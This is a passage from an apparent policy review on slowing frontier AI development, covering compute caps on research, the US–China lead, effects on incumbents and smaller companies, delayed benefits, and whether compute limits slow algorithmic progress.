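If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones may overtake them. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a one-year delay could use up the lead. Lifland also considers the lead far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, and concludes that the United States needs a deal with China.

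Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight, and that American companies need time to improve their security. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Avoiding such setbacks could offset some of the slowdown from pacing.

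Parrack's main argument is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both companies had been spending 64% of their compute on research, the 15% cap would leave the American company with roughly 18% less research compute than its uncapped rival, and it would progress about 10% more slowly. A cap of 18% would make them equal (own calculation, using the square-root rule).

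The danger of being overtaken during a one-year slowdown therefore looks manageable if the compute advantage lasts. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled several companies' chips in one project, both of which Parrack considers. A cap of 5% would be much riskier, since the American company would do research at about half its rival's speed (own calculation).

### Incumbents and smaller companies

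Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Applying the same percentage cap on research compute to every company would preserve the existing order, because a company with ten times as many chips would still have ten times as much research compute. Large companies can also spread the cost of audits over more revenue.

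In reply, Amodei proposes applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. That would help smaller companies catch up. A leader with a million H100s and a 15% cap on research use would have 150,000 for research, and an exempt rival that used 64% of its chips for research could match that with about 234,000 in total (own calculation). But the exemption would end just as the rival reached the frontier, and the leaders would keep their customers and data. The exemption would also weaken the slowdown if several exempt companies were close behind.

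By contrast, a company that slows down on its own may fall behind. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose most of any lead if it alone waited 90 days. This helps explain why it chose 14 days for itself and wants a law for the rest. Häggström rejects this excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

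### Lost benefits

Slower progress also delays the good that AI could do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still thinks some delay is worth the reduction in risk.

A cap on research harms today's customers less than a general slowdown does, since it can free chips to serve them. But Gan finds that customers lose later, because the cap delays both better models and the point when a company no longer needs its research chips and could move them to customers. Whether it does less harm to take compute for safety from research or from customers depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. In Gan's baseline, taking it from research does less harm if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the compute.

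Gan's model also shows why a slowdown does not always reduce risk. Each increase in capability adds the same danger however slowly it comes, and a slowdown adds months in which people use a dangerous model. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time. In the scenario where a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts that chance to 51% without slowing capabilities research. The probabilities are assumptions about a hypothetical future, but the result is a reason to require more safety research along with any slowdown.

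### Progress through algorithms

A limit on compute may fail if developers can keep improving their methods without more compute. This is less of a problem if new methods depend heavily on experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. If the assumption is right, a cap on all research compute would also slow algorithmic progress, but a limit on only final training runs mostly wouldn't.

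The paper calls its assumption contestable because it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI researchers learned to get far more from each experiment, or to find better methods mostly by reasoning, a compute cap would slow progress less than the AI Futures Project expects. A waiting period would be less affected, because it keeps the most capable model out of the research for a fixed time, however little compute that research needs.
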